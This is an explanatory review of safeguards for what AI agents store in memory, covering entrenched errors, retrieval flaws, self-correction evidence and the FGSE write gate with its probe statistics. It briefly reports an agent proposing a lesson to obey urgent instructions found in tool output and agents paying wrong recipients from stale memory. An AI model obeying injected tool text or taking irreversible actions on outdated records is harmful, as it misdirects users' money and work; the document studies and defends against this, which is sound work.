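# Safeguards for what AI agents write to memory: checks before storage, source records, expiry, re-testing and human review

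## How agents store lessons and skills, and how errors become entrenched

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It calls a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, and uses the result to choose its next step. When a task ends, the agent normally loses what it found out, because the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, stay fixed. Developers therefore give the agent a memory store, a set of records outside the weights that it writes as it works and reads in later tasks. A coding assistant can then remember a project's conventions from one week to the next without retraining.

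Mistakes also do more harm when an agent has a store, because they can carry over into later tasks instead of being lost when the task ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harmful record may be months old and that filtering the current prompt does not remove it. The paper's survey of 435 works found that research focuses more on gathering and retrieving records than on governing, recovering or giving them up.

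### One agent, two tasks

Suppose a coding agent fixes a date parser in a company's repository and runs the test suite, and eleven tests fail with connection errors. The agent switches the test runner from parallel to one-at-a-time, runs the suite again, and everything passes. The tests had failed because the database needed twenty seconds to start, and it was up by the second run. The agent never finds this out, and it writes to its store: "Run the tests in this repository one at a time. Parallel runs break the database connection."

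A week later, the same agent has to add a refund feature. Before it starts, the software around the model searches the store for records that resemble the new task and pastes the best matches into the model's context. The search returns the note because it names the repository and its tests. The agent follows the note, waits forty minutes for a suite that should take six, and sees every test pass. It then writes a second note, recording that one-at-a-time runs are reliable here. Two records now support a false claim, and the newer one looks like independent confirmation.

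*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Managing covers whatever happens to a record between storage and use. The note about parallel tests was not managed at all, and it has become an entrenched error, meaning a wrong memory or skill that survives because later work relies on it or repeats it.

### What the store holds

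The same agent might keep four kinds of record. A fact is a statement about the world, such as "the staging server runs version 15 of the database". A lesson is a sentence or rule about how to act, drawn from a past task, like the note on running tests. A trajectory is the log of a past task, such as every command and output from the date-parser job, in order. A skill is a reusable procedure, stored as code or written instructions, such as a script that rebuilds the test database and fills it with sample customers. Many papers use terms from psychology instead. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes a scheme in which facts are semantic memory, past events are episodic memory, and skills and behaviours are procedural memory.

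Trajectories keep the context along with a good deal of noise, according to *HyperSkill* (2026), while lessons and workflows apply more widely but drop procedural detail. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a coding agent with raw logs of earlier tasks in its context needed about 34% fewer steps than one without memory. On the harder tasks, though, the agent with raw logs read 16 to 33 million input tokens (word fragments), compared with about 6 million for agents with compressed memories.

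Compression also separates lessons from their evidence, and this second problem matters more for safeguards. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) notes that once an agent stores a reflection on a task, the reflection becomes a separate entry from the log behind it. The coding agent's lesson no longer includes the eleven connection errors that might have let a later reader spot the mistake.

### Four ways a wrong entry arises

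In the note about parallel tests, the agent blames a failure on the wrong cause. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reports the same problem in logs of Reflexion, an early method in which an agent writes a self-critique after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. The agent was working in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In 16 of the 50 environments where it had to write at least one critique, half or more of its later critiques were near copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 critiques from those 16 mentioned the object that the task was about. In one, the simulator told the agent at every attempt to put a cooled mug in the coffee machine, but the agent wrote fourteen notes about a tomato and a microwave. When the researchers wiped the memory before each attempt, the agent completed two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, where it had previously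 needed seven and eight. It still failed the other 14, so the notes cannot be the only cause of those failures. The logs come from gpt-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old, whereas gpt-4o-mini always named the right object. In a related case, which *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) calls the self-confirmation trap, the agent stores a lesson that endorses its own mistake.

An agent can learn a wrong lesson from an accurate account of a run if the result was due to luck. If an unreliable upload test happens to pass just after the agent clears the build cache, the agent may store "clear the cache when the upload test fails" as a fix. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) isolated the effect of chance in 256 invented workplaces. Each had two interchangeable tools, one with a recorded success rate of 80–93% and the other with 50–70%. A scripted run used one of the tools, and the experimenter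 decided whether the run succeeded. A model wrote a lesson from the run, then a fresh session of the same model, which could see the full reliability record, picked a tool for the next run.

Across 11 current models, lessons from bad luck did far more harm than lessons from good luck. After a chance failure of the better tool, models that read the resulting lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, against 0.4% with an irrelevant note. After a lucky success of the worse tool, the rates were 0.4% and 0.3%. Models varied widely after a chance failure, with a rate of 39.1% for Qwen 3.8 Max and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of the effect came from workplaces whose records didn't settle whether one failure makes another more likely, so switching tools there was not clearly a mistake. The low rate after lucky successes may not hold outside the experiment, because every model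 tested could check the lesson against the record, while an agent that reads "clear the cache" a month later often has no such record.

A rule can also be right where the agent learned it but wrong elsewhere in the same codebase. For example, "Validate dates in the form handler" works for the web form but does nothing for a bulk import that bypasses the form. Chen and colleagues studied this problem on tasks from 12 real Python repositories, where an agent built up a memory from solving earlier tasks before attempting a later one. On tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, having it raised the success rate from 35.3% to as much as 42.6%. On tasks that the agent nearly always solved anyway, memories from histories that included unrelated work did slightly more harm than good (3.7% against 3.2%).

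The team then read failed runs on tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory, and found 115 in which the memory had visibly shaped the bad decision. Most often the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage, sometimes after it had found the correct file. In other runs, the old solution rested on assumptions that did not hold, the agent changed more than the task required, or it kept to the remembered approach despite contrary evidence. Mismatched assumptions caused more failures when the memory held only earlier tasks relevant to the new one than when it also held unrelated work.

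Some entries are true when the agent writes them but become false later, as when the staging server moves to version 16 and nobody tells the agent. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, give the example of an assistant that reimburses a friend by phone number, stores the payment details, and pays a stranger after the number passes to someone else. They built 787 tasks in simulated apps and changed the underlying databases between sessions without any signal. On the 700 tasks in their main comparison, an agent with ordinary retrieval memory succeeded 83.4% of the time before the change and 18.4% after it. An agent with no memory succeeded 68.9% of the time after the change. The agent with memory also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, compared with one by the agent without memory.

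### Why retrieval lets wrong records through

None of these errors makes a record harder to find. Most stores rank records by similarity. An embedding model turns the query and each record into lists of numbers, *q* and *m*, and the search returns the records with the highest cosine, *q·m* / (|*q*||*m*|). Some stores add a freshness bonus, making the score similarity + λ*d*^age, where *d* is below 1 so that the bonus shrinks as the record ages. Neither formula measures whether a record is true, so a wrong note about running tests matches a query about running tests as well as a correct note would. The wrong note may well be newer, in which case the bonus raises its score above the correct note's.

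*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured the problem on real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Similarity search put an outdated version first on 53% of queries. Re-sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. But both versions still appeared in the top five on 97% of queries, and one of the two models given the results answered worse with the re-sorted list than with the original. Sorting by date also doesn't help with lessons drawn from a misdiagnosed failure or a lucky fix, because the store holds no newer, correct version.

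The model that reads a record also often fails to catch errors in it. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in the memory of a 30-billion-parameter model and followed them through a dialogue. At the end, 80% of the values were still there, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the corrupted record. When the model had to look for the fault without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases. Rewriting the memory does not always correct it either. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traced a run in which wrong claims persisted through successive rewrites of a summary, even though observations contradicted them. It also cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues in which errors in retrieved experiences spread to later tasks.

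Deleting a wrong record is sometimes enough to correct an agent's behavior. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent had recorded that it must build towers by throwing blocks rather than placing them, and its tallest-tower score rose after the experimenters erased that belief. When the task depends on the information in the record, however, someone has to supply the correct version. In *StateWise* (2026), an agent scored 80.7% on a measure of task performance with one correct record in place. It scored 45.3% when that record was deleted, only modestly better than when it was corrupted.

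### More memory, worse agents

These experiments track an error over one task or a few sessions. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, ran agents for longer and asked whether an agent should keep its conclusions at all. They tested three open-weight models on household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and elementary science (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, updating its memory as it went. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks it had never trained on.

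They compared four designs. One kept only logs of trajectories and their outcomes, one kept only abstractions (rules, summaries and skills the agent inferred from those logs), and one kept both. The fourth, Anti-Persistence, kept the logs, wrote guidance for the current task when past outcomes suggested that this would help, and discarded the guidance afterwards. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, final success was 53.5% with trajectories, 49.0% with abstractions, 49.3% with both and 59.9% with Anti-Persistence. An agent without memory averaged about 41%, so every kind of memory helped on average. Adding abstractions to the logs lowered success in seven of the nine combinations, compared with keeping the logs alone.

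Anti-Persistence differs from the other designs in more than what it discards, so the more informative test varies only whether the agent keeps its guidance.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

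Storing guidance reduced performance in all four settings, most of all for the weaker model. With stored guidance, Llama-4-Scout did worse on ALFWorld than it did with no memory (29.3%).

Wang and colleagues' explanation distinguishes two ways an error can recur. In reuse, the agent retrieves a wrong rule and follows it, and deleting the rule stops this. In what they call error reproduction, the wrong rule shapes a run, the log of that run goes into the store, and the agent later infers a new rule from the log that repeats the old mistake. The coding agent's second note arose this way. Deleting the first note would leave the log and the second note in place.

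In one model, the risk that an agent adds a bad rule in a single round of inference is the product *q* × α × η. *q* is the chance that the logs it studies come from runs with a bad rule in context, α is the chance that the new rule it infers from those logs is also bad, and η is the chance that the bad new rule is stored. With illustrative values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the agent adds a bad rule in this way in 18% of rounds. Rejecting two thirds of the bad candidate rules before storage lowers that to 6%, as does excluding two thirds of the logs from runs with a bad rule in context.

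The evidence that bad rules produce more bad rules is weaker than the evidence that storing rules hurts performance. The researchers flagged a rule as bad if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than other rules, by up to 55 points. But a rule retrieved mainly on hard tasks can be flagged without doing any harm, and the paper doesn't report how many rules were in each group. The results are therefore consistent with this effect but don't establish it. Under Anti-Persistence, bad rules could still spread indirectly, because discarded guidance leaves traces in the logs.

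Two smaller experiments give reason not to read the paper as a case for storing no conclusions. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Correct skills thus added about five successes and wrong ones removed about one, so a way to separate them in storage would be valuable. On WebShop, having a stronger model vet each new skill before storage raised the abstraction-only design from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the vetted skills to Anti-Persistence lowered that design from 56.0% to 44.0%. Vetting improved the store of conclusions but did not make it better than fresh inference from the logs.

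### The safeguards in order of use

A designer who does keep lessons and skills can intervene at six points in the loop.

| Safeguard | What it does | Which errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Write gate | Makes a candidate entry pass a check before storage | Wrong cause, luck and excess breadth, if the check goes beyond the original run; not a fact that changes later |
| Provenance | Records where an entry came from, what evidence supports it and how it was altered | None alone; helps a later check spot a wrong cause, a lucky run, a rule broader than its evidence or an old fact |
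| Withdrawal | Takes a bad entry, and whatever derives from it, out of use | None alone; removes all four once another check has found them |
| Expiry | Ends an entry's use after a set time or event unless someone renews it | Changed facts |
| Re-testing | Repeats a test on an entry already in use | Changed facts; also luck and excess breadth, if the new runs differ from the old |
| Human review | Puts an entry before a person when no cheap test can settle it | All four, if the reviewer can see the evidence |

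## Deciding what evidence a lesson needs

Before an agent can write a lesson, it has to judge whether a run succeeded and why. It can base that judgment on external feedback, which is information about success from outside the model, such as a test result. Otherwise it has only its own reading of the log. Experiments since 2023 have mostly found that reflection helps when reliable external feedback guides it. Without such feedback, the results range from large gains to large losses.

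### What Reflexion's agents had to go on

In Reflexion, the method that produced the fourteen notes about a tomato and a microwave, an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model writes a critique from the score and the log. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used different evaluators for different kinds of task. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the reference answer. In the household simulator ALFWorld, the best results came from a hand-written rule that triggered a critique when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the agent wrote up to six unit tests and ran its code against them.

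With GPT-4, the method raised the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, the share fell from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests, which the agent writes itself. When a wrong program passes all of them, the agent submits it and stops trying. Of the programs that passed, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP.

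The agent's tests also rejected correct programs. Of the programs that failed the tests, 40% were correct on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues preferred this error to accepting a faulty program, because an agent that looks again may notice the bad test and keep its code. The error does more harm once the agent has a lasting memory store, because a false failure can then produce a lesson about a fault that never existed.

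An experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems measured the effects of tests and self-critiques separately. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems alone, 60% with tests only, and 68% with both tests and self-critiques. With self-critiques only, it solved 52%, fewer than with neither, because it could not tell when its code was already right and kept editing. Each eight-point gap is only four problems, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

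### Correcting answers without feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined how much of the reported gain came from the feedback. They had a model answer a question, review its answer and try again, until either its answer matched the correct one or the model decided to stop. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the correct answer was used to stop the loop, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds when the model decided. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the correct answer and fell to 41.8% without it. GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems also fell when the model decided, from 95.5% to 89.0%.

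The condition with the correct answer was almost certain to succeed, because the loop stopped at a right answer and retried only wrong ones. Huang and colleagues pointed out that earlier gains on reasoning tasks, including Reflexion's, also relied on access to correct answers, which a deployed agent rarely has.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research up to May 2024 and similarly found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks from its own feedback. The main difficulty was producing accurate feedback. Correction did work with reliable external feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, and on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers break into parts that the model can check separately.

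The "cannot" in Huang and colleagues' title is too strong for newer models. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a second pass with no outside information. The models' average score rose on every benchmark. The gains were largest on puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula, where a model can check an answer by substituting the values. The second pass removed about two thirds of the errors there and turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong.

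On general reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, up to 13.25% of answers changed from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 had this highest rate on one multiple-choice set, where it lost 38% of the answers it first got right. Its score hardly changed because it also corrected 12.75% of its answers.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for this trade. If *A* is the accuracy before revision, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

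(1 − *A*)*R* − *AH*.

Revision therefore raises accuracy only when *R*/*H* is greater than *A*/(1 − *A*). A model that is right 90% of the time has to repair wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about 6.5. It started at 89% accuracy and needed a ratio above 8, so it lost 1.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% on school mathematics and gained 25 points, even though it spoiled 19% of its right answers.

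Across 29 open-weight models, revising answers unaided lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Prompts and token limits differed between settings, so these counts reflect those differences as much as the models. Still, both these counts and Stav and colleagues' results indicate that an agent's own review is useful evidence when it can check the work against explicit conditions, and much less dependable otherwise.

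### From revised answers to stored lessons

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) tested an agent that keeps a growing playbook of advice drawn from its own runs, and compared playbooks written with and without correct answers. On AppWorld's simulated apps, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without a playbook, 59.4% with one written with access to correct solutions, and 57.2% with one written only from execution results, such as whether the agent's code ran.

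Results differed on FiNER, a task that assigns one of 139 categories to items in financial filings. A wrong category produces no error message. When the agent updated its playbook after each question, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% if it was told the correct category and fell to 67.3% if it was not. On a second financial test, which requires applying formulas, accuracy rose even without correct answers, from 67.5% to 78.5%, compared with 76.5% with them. The paper lists formula correctness among the richer kinds of feedback, which may explain why the agent improved on this test without correct answers.

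Accurate feedback can also have too little detail to support a diagnosis. If an agent takes thirty actions and is told only that it failed, it has to guess which action was wrong. In the Reflexion logs that Dixit and colleagues studied, the agent got stuck repeating near-identical critiques in 17% of the programming problems examined, where a failing test shows the exact case that failed. In ALFWorld and online shopping, where the feedback was only pass or fail, the rates were 32% and 82%. These tasks differ in many ways besides feedback, and the programming figure is based on only 23 problems.

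Dixit and colleagues also changed the feedback while keeping the tasks the same. In the 16 ALFWorld environments where the agent had been stuck, a small program copied the failed actions and the simulator's responses from the log into the prompt for the critique. The share of critiques that named the right object rose from zero to 86%. The agent solved three of the 16 environments, compared with two without memory, so better evidence improved the critiques far more than it improved the agent's success.

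### Agents copy what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared the effects of a weak check on new records, a strong check and no check. They tested three agents, built mainly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networked devices. Each agent stored past tasks with its outputs, rather than lessons, and retrieved records of similar tasks as examples.

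Each version of an agent began with the same 100 or 180 records in memory. One version never added records, another added every run, and a third added only the runs that a language model judged good. The fourth added only runs whose output matched the correct answer closely enough, as a stand-in for careful human review. The researchers also tested a rule that deletes a record once the agent has retrieved it several times and the tasks that used it have gone badly on average. The same judge that decided which runs to add also decided how those tasks had gone.

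| How the store changes | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Adds every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Adds runs a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, with history-based deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Adds runs that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with history-based deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

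Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new in all three cases, though only barely for network attacks. The model judge's results were mixed. On health records, it admitted about 1,780 of some 2,300 runs, while the agent answered only 31% of the questions correctly. The contamination rate (the share of stored entries that are wrong) must therefore have been well over half, yet the agent still did far better than with no new records. On the driving task, the agent did worse with the same kind of judge than with no new records.

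Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. The more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. As the store grows, the agent finds closer matches and copies more, whether the stored output is right or wrong. The pattern also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

To isolate the effect of errors, the team reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored output with the correct path. At first, the agent did worse with every version of the store than with its error-free copy. The gap widened over time when the agent added every run or relied on the model judge. The gap closed when the agent used the strict check, and after roughly 2,000 tasks it did slightly better with the original store than with the error-free copy. The agent performed about equally well with the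 error-free copies of the two looser stores, although one was much larger, so the extra records added little once the errors were gone.

Deletion depended on the judge even more than addition did. With the correct answers as judge, history-based deletion raised performance by 0.9 to 4.3 points. With the model as judge, it raised performance by 0.7 points on health records but lowered it by 3.0 on driving and 7.6 on network attacks, probably because the model misjudged good outcomes and useful records were deleted. A simpler rule, which deletes records the agent has rarely retrieved recently, needs no judge. It shrank the stores by 60% to 85% and never lowered performance by more than 1.5 points. Applying both rules with the correct answers as judge left only 82 to 323 records, and performance ranged from about one point below to four points above the level without deletion.

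These are upper estimates of what a strict check can achieve, because the researchers had correct answers for every task. They also apply to whole runs used as examples, and an agent may follow a one-sentence lesson less closely than a worked example.

### Why one true outcome can still mislead

Even a perfect verifier would only show whether a run succeeded, while a lesson is usually a claim that some action caused the success and will do so again. Suppose the unreliable upload test that passed after the agent cleared the build cache passes 70% of the time whatever the agent does, and the agent starts with a 20% belief that clearing the cache is a complete cure. A pass is certain if the cure is real and 70% likely if it isn't, so one pass multiplies the odds by only 1/0.7, which raises the belief from 20% to about 26%. Ten passes in a row would raise it to about 90%.

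*Lessons from Luck*, the experiment with two tools of known reliability, found that models can depart widely from this arithmetic. Its records covered 180 to 365 runs of each tool. For a tool with 211 successes in 240 runs, one more failure lowers the success rate from 87.9% to 87.6%, still far above the worse tool's rate. Yet a lesson written after such a failure led some models to switch tools.

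The lesson changed the choice of tool by about 4 percentage points when the record stated that failures were independent, which made switching plainly an error, and by 18 points when the record left open whether they were. The lesson also had little effect unless a failure was reported with it. When the reader learned that the previous run had succeeded, it chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time with the same lesson.

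Nakayashiki suspects that the harm comes from the instruction for writing lessons, which was taken from an existing memory method called ReasoningBank. After a failed run, the model has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat, which presumes that there was something to fix. Adding a three-sentence note to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced how often the agent chose the worse tool after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for both successes and failures that let the model write that nothing needs to change reduced it to 3.1%.

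Neither wording worked for every model. Mistral Large 4 stayed between 15% and 18% under all three instructions. The study did not include a tool that had really broken, so the gentler instructions might also stop an agent from learning about a real change.

The other remedy is to run more trials, including some without the lesson. The agent in the upload example can learn the 70% figure only by running the test without clearing the cache. How many trials it needs depends on the size of the effect. If a lesson raises success from 60% to 70%, detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standards takes about 350 runs with the lesson and 350 without. If it raises success from 20% to 80%, about a dozen of each are enough. Trials should also vary the order of tasks. Nakayashiki cites work by Ye and colleagues in which the gains from two memory methods changed considerably between repeated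 runs and between task orders.

Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct a wrong explanation. The coding agent that blamed parallel test runs for its connection errors could run the tests one at a time ten more times and they would pass each time, because the database would be up. A single parallel run with the database already started would expose the mistake. Repeating the original task also fails to reveal when a rule is too broad. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), lessons kept only because they improved performance on the task they came from were especially prone to accumulate errors.

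### Ranking the evidence

No experiment compares every kind of evidence on the same tasks, so any ranking is partly a judgment. The ranking below puts first the evidence that an incorrect run is least likely to produce and that depends least on the model's own view. The best evidence is often missing when the agent writes its lesson. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) notes that signals from the environment are more reliable than reflection but often sparse and late. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists what an agent can normally see for itself, such as exit codes, public tests, tool errors and confirmation pages.

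A second model's judgment ranks low as evidence because it may repeat the first model's mistakes. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* that when a model overrates wrong records it wrote, even a more capable judge can overrate them too.

| Evidence, strongest first | What it can establish | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Environment state, such as a refund now present in the database | The intended result exists | The check may come too early or miss side effects; the result doesn't reveal which step produced it |
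| Hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works | The work meets conditions that the agent could not tailor it to | The tests may omit a requirement or fail at random; a bare pass or fail gives no cause |
| Visible tests | The work handles the listed cases; a failure can identify the broken one | The agent can fit its work to those cases, and tests it writes itself may be wrong |
| Tool errors | A particular step failed, often with a stated reason | A run without errors can still be wrong; the message may describe a symptom, like the refused database connections |
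| A second model's verdict | The log contains a visible fault, or the work breaks a stated condition | The judge may share the writer's mistakes or approve most of what it sees |
| The agent's own opinion | A possible explanation worth testing; sometimes a real error, where answers are easy to check | The agent may overturn right answers or endorse its own mistake |

The order applies to judging whether a run succeeded. A tool error is often more useful than a hidden test for finding out why a run failed, because it points to a step. An agent working on refunds does best to record the database entry, or its absence, as evidence of the outcome, and the rejected call with its error message as evidence of the cause.

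## Testing a written lesson before storing it

Even strong evidence that a task succeeded does not show how a lesson from it will affect later tasks. A write gate can test this before storing the lesson by running the agent on further tasks, with and without the lesson, and comparing the scores. The test has to include the agent because a written lesson, unlike a script, has an effect only when an agent reads it.

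*When Should Agents Remember?* proposes such a gate, called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE). The researchers first let an agent write lessons with no gate. Many lessons improved performance on tasks like the original but hurt it on tasks that only looked like the original. Broad lessons did the most harm, and adding a condition for when to apply them fixed some of these lessons.

### One lesson goes through the gate

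In one of the paper's examples, from the calendar app in AppWorld, the agent proposes that it should edit the existing event instead of creating a new one when a request mentions rescheduling. FGSE rewrites the proposal in four parts. The precondition is that the request mentions "reschedule", and the behavior change is to edit the existing event. The expected effect is a result that a program can observe, which here might be that the event has a new time and the calendar has no extra events. The verifier is the program that scores the task, which in AppWorld checks the apps' databases.

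The agent then tests the lesson without changing its store. It attempts 40 tasks both with and without the lesson. These tasks, called probes, are used only to see what the lesson does.

- Eight transfer probes meet the precondition but differ from the original task in wording, tools or details.
- Sixteen falsification probes try to make the lesson fail. They include tasks at the edge of the precondition, tasks just outside it, similar tasks that the agent has solved before, and decoys that need different behavior, such as a request to add a second event.
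- Sixteen regression probes come from an archive of tasks that the agent already solves.

Let Δ be the score on a probe with the lesson minus the score without it, where scores run from 0 to 1. FGSE computes three statistics:

*G* = the average of Δ over the transfer probes

*P* = the share of falsification probes where Δ is negative or the expected effect is missing

*D* = the average of max(0, −Δ) over the regression probes

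It stores the lesson only if *G* ≥ 0.03, *P* ≤ 0.05 and *D* ≤ 0.01. *D* counts only losses, so an improvement on one archived task cannot offset damage to another.

| Calendar lesson | Required | As proposed | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer gain (*G*) | at least 3% | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| Falsification failures (*P*) | at most 5% | 3 of 16 (18.8%) | 0 of 16 |
| Regression damage (*D*) | at most 1% | 2.7% | 0.8% |

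The proposed lesson was useful but too broad, because the agent also applied it when a user wanted to create a second event, cancel one or change only a reminder. When a lesson has enough gain but fails another test, FGSE looks for a narrower precondition that excludes the failures and keeps most of the successes. In this case, the new precondition required that exactly one event match and that the user explicitly ask to change its time. FGSE then rebuilt the probes, ran them again and stored the lesson. FGSE allows only one such attempt and rejects a lesson that still fails.

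Some lessons cannot be made safe by narrowing them. In a test of resistance to malicious instructions, the agent proposed a lesson to follow any tool output that contained an urgent instruction or an apparent verification token. The lesson helped on several transfer probes, but FGSE rejected it because it failed 5 of 16 falsification probes and no simple condition separated the cases where it helped from those where it failed.

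The expected effect needs careful wording because the formula for *P* counts a probe as a failure whenever the effect is missing, even on a task where the lesson should do nothing. For example, the expected effect of one of the paper's sample lessons is that a flight search contains a return date, but a correct search for a one-way flight would not have one. A conditional effect, such as "if the user asked for a round trip, the search has both dates", avoids rejecting the lesson for that reason.

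### Which tests make the difference

In one run, FGSE stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had enough transfer gain but failed on average 22.8% of their falsification probes and caused 4.9% regression damage. A gate that tested only for improvement would have stored these too, roughly doubling the number of stored lessons. The paper does not report how many rejected lessons would have helped in use, so FGSE's false reject rate is unknown.

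The best evidence for the gate comes from ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced one of its components at a time. A harmful lesson here is a stored one that lowers the agent's scores on held-out tasks.

| Version of the gate | Harmful lessons | Regression damage | Transfer gain | AppWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 3.6% | 1.3% | 12.9% | 78.8% |
| No falsification probes | 10.6% | 4.1% | 11.7% | 75.8% |
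| No regression archive | 8.1% | 5.2% | 12.2% | 76.9% |
| No transfer probes | 8.2% | 3.1% | 9.8% | 74.9% |
| Free-form lessons instead of four parts | 11.3% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 72.9% |
| No narrowing | 4.4% | 1.8% | 10.6% | 75.4% |
| A model's judgment instead of executable checks | 9.4% | 3.9% | 10.1% | 74.1% |

Removing falsification probes nearly tripled the share of harmful lessons but hardly changed transfer gain, so an agent that measured only gain would have had little sign of the problem. Removing the archive quadrupled regression damage. Narrowing mainly preserved useful lessons and had less effect on safety. Replacing the executable checks with a model's opinion removed most of the protection, which reflects the wider problem of models judging their own lessons.

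Free-form lessons did worst, which suggests that writing down when a lesson applies matters as much as any of the probes. Writing this down is also the easiest part of the method to copy.

The ablation reliability figures come without error ranges or the number of lessons behind each rate. If each rate covered 104 lessons, 3.6% would be about four lessons and 10.6% about eleven. According to an appendix, the version without falsification stores every lesson that improves the original task. That would remove the other probes as well, so the falsification probes may not account for the whole rise.

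The paper's main comparison is weaker evidence because FGSE's rivals have different designs and often use different models. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, FGSE with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 39.8% and a basic GPT-4 agent scored 14.4%, but the two differ in model, design and memory. When both agents used GPT-4o, FGSE scored 39.2% and the best rival 36.7%. On AppWorld, FGSE completed 78.8% of tasks and the playbook method from *Agentic Context Engineering* completed 68.2%. Both used DeepSeek-V3.1, but they still differ in more than the gate.

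### What sixteen clean probes prove

A single failure in 16 is 6.25%, which is over the 5% limit. A lesson therefore passes the falsification test only with a clean sheet. If it fails in a share *p* of cases, and the probes are independent, the chance of a clean sheet is

(1 − *p*)^16.

A lesson that fails 10% of probes has about a 19% chance of passing the gate that tests lessons before storage. If the agent proposes the lesson again after each of five tasks and the gate uses new probes each time, the chance that it passes at least once is about 64%. The gate should therefore keep a record of rejected lessons and compare new proposals with it.

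If all 16 probes pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence, because the same formula, (1 − *p*)^16, equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 17%. Showing that the rate is below 5% at that confidence level takes 59 probes without a failure.

| True failure rate | Passes 16 probes | Passes 59 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 55% |
| 5% | 44% | 5% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 3% | almost never |

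The longer test also rejects 45% of lessons that fail only 1% of the time. To keep such lessons, a designer has to allow a few failures and run even more probes.

These figures assume that the probes are independent draws from the cases in which the agent will use the lesson, and that nobody used them to write or narrow the lesson. Sixteen variations on one calendar request provide much less evidence than sixteen independent tests. FGSE also selects probes that are likely to expose failures. Passing all of these harder probes may mean that failures in ordinary use are rarer than 17%, but it cannot rule out a kind of failure that the probe generator did not cover. The selection still helps to find faults. With about eight probes per lesson, it caught roughly twice as many harmful lessons as random selection.

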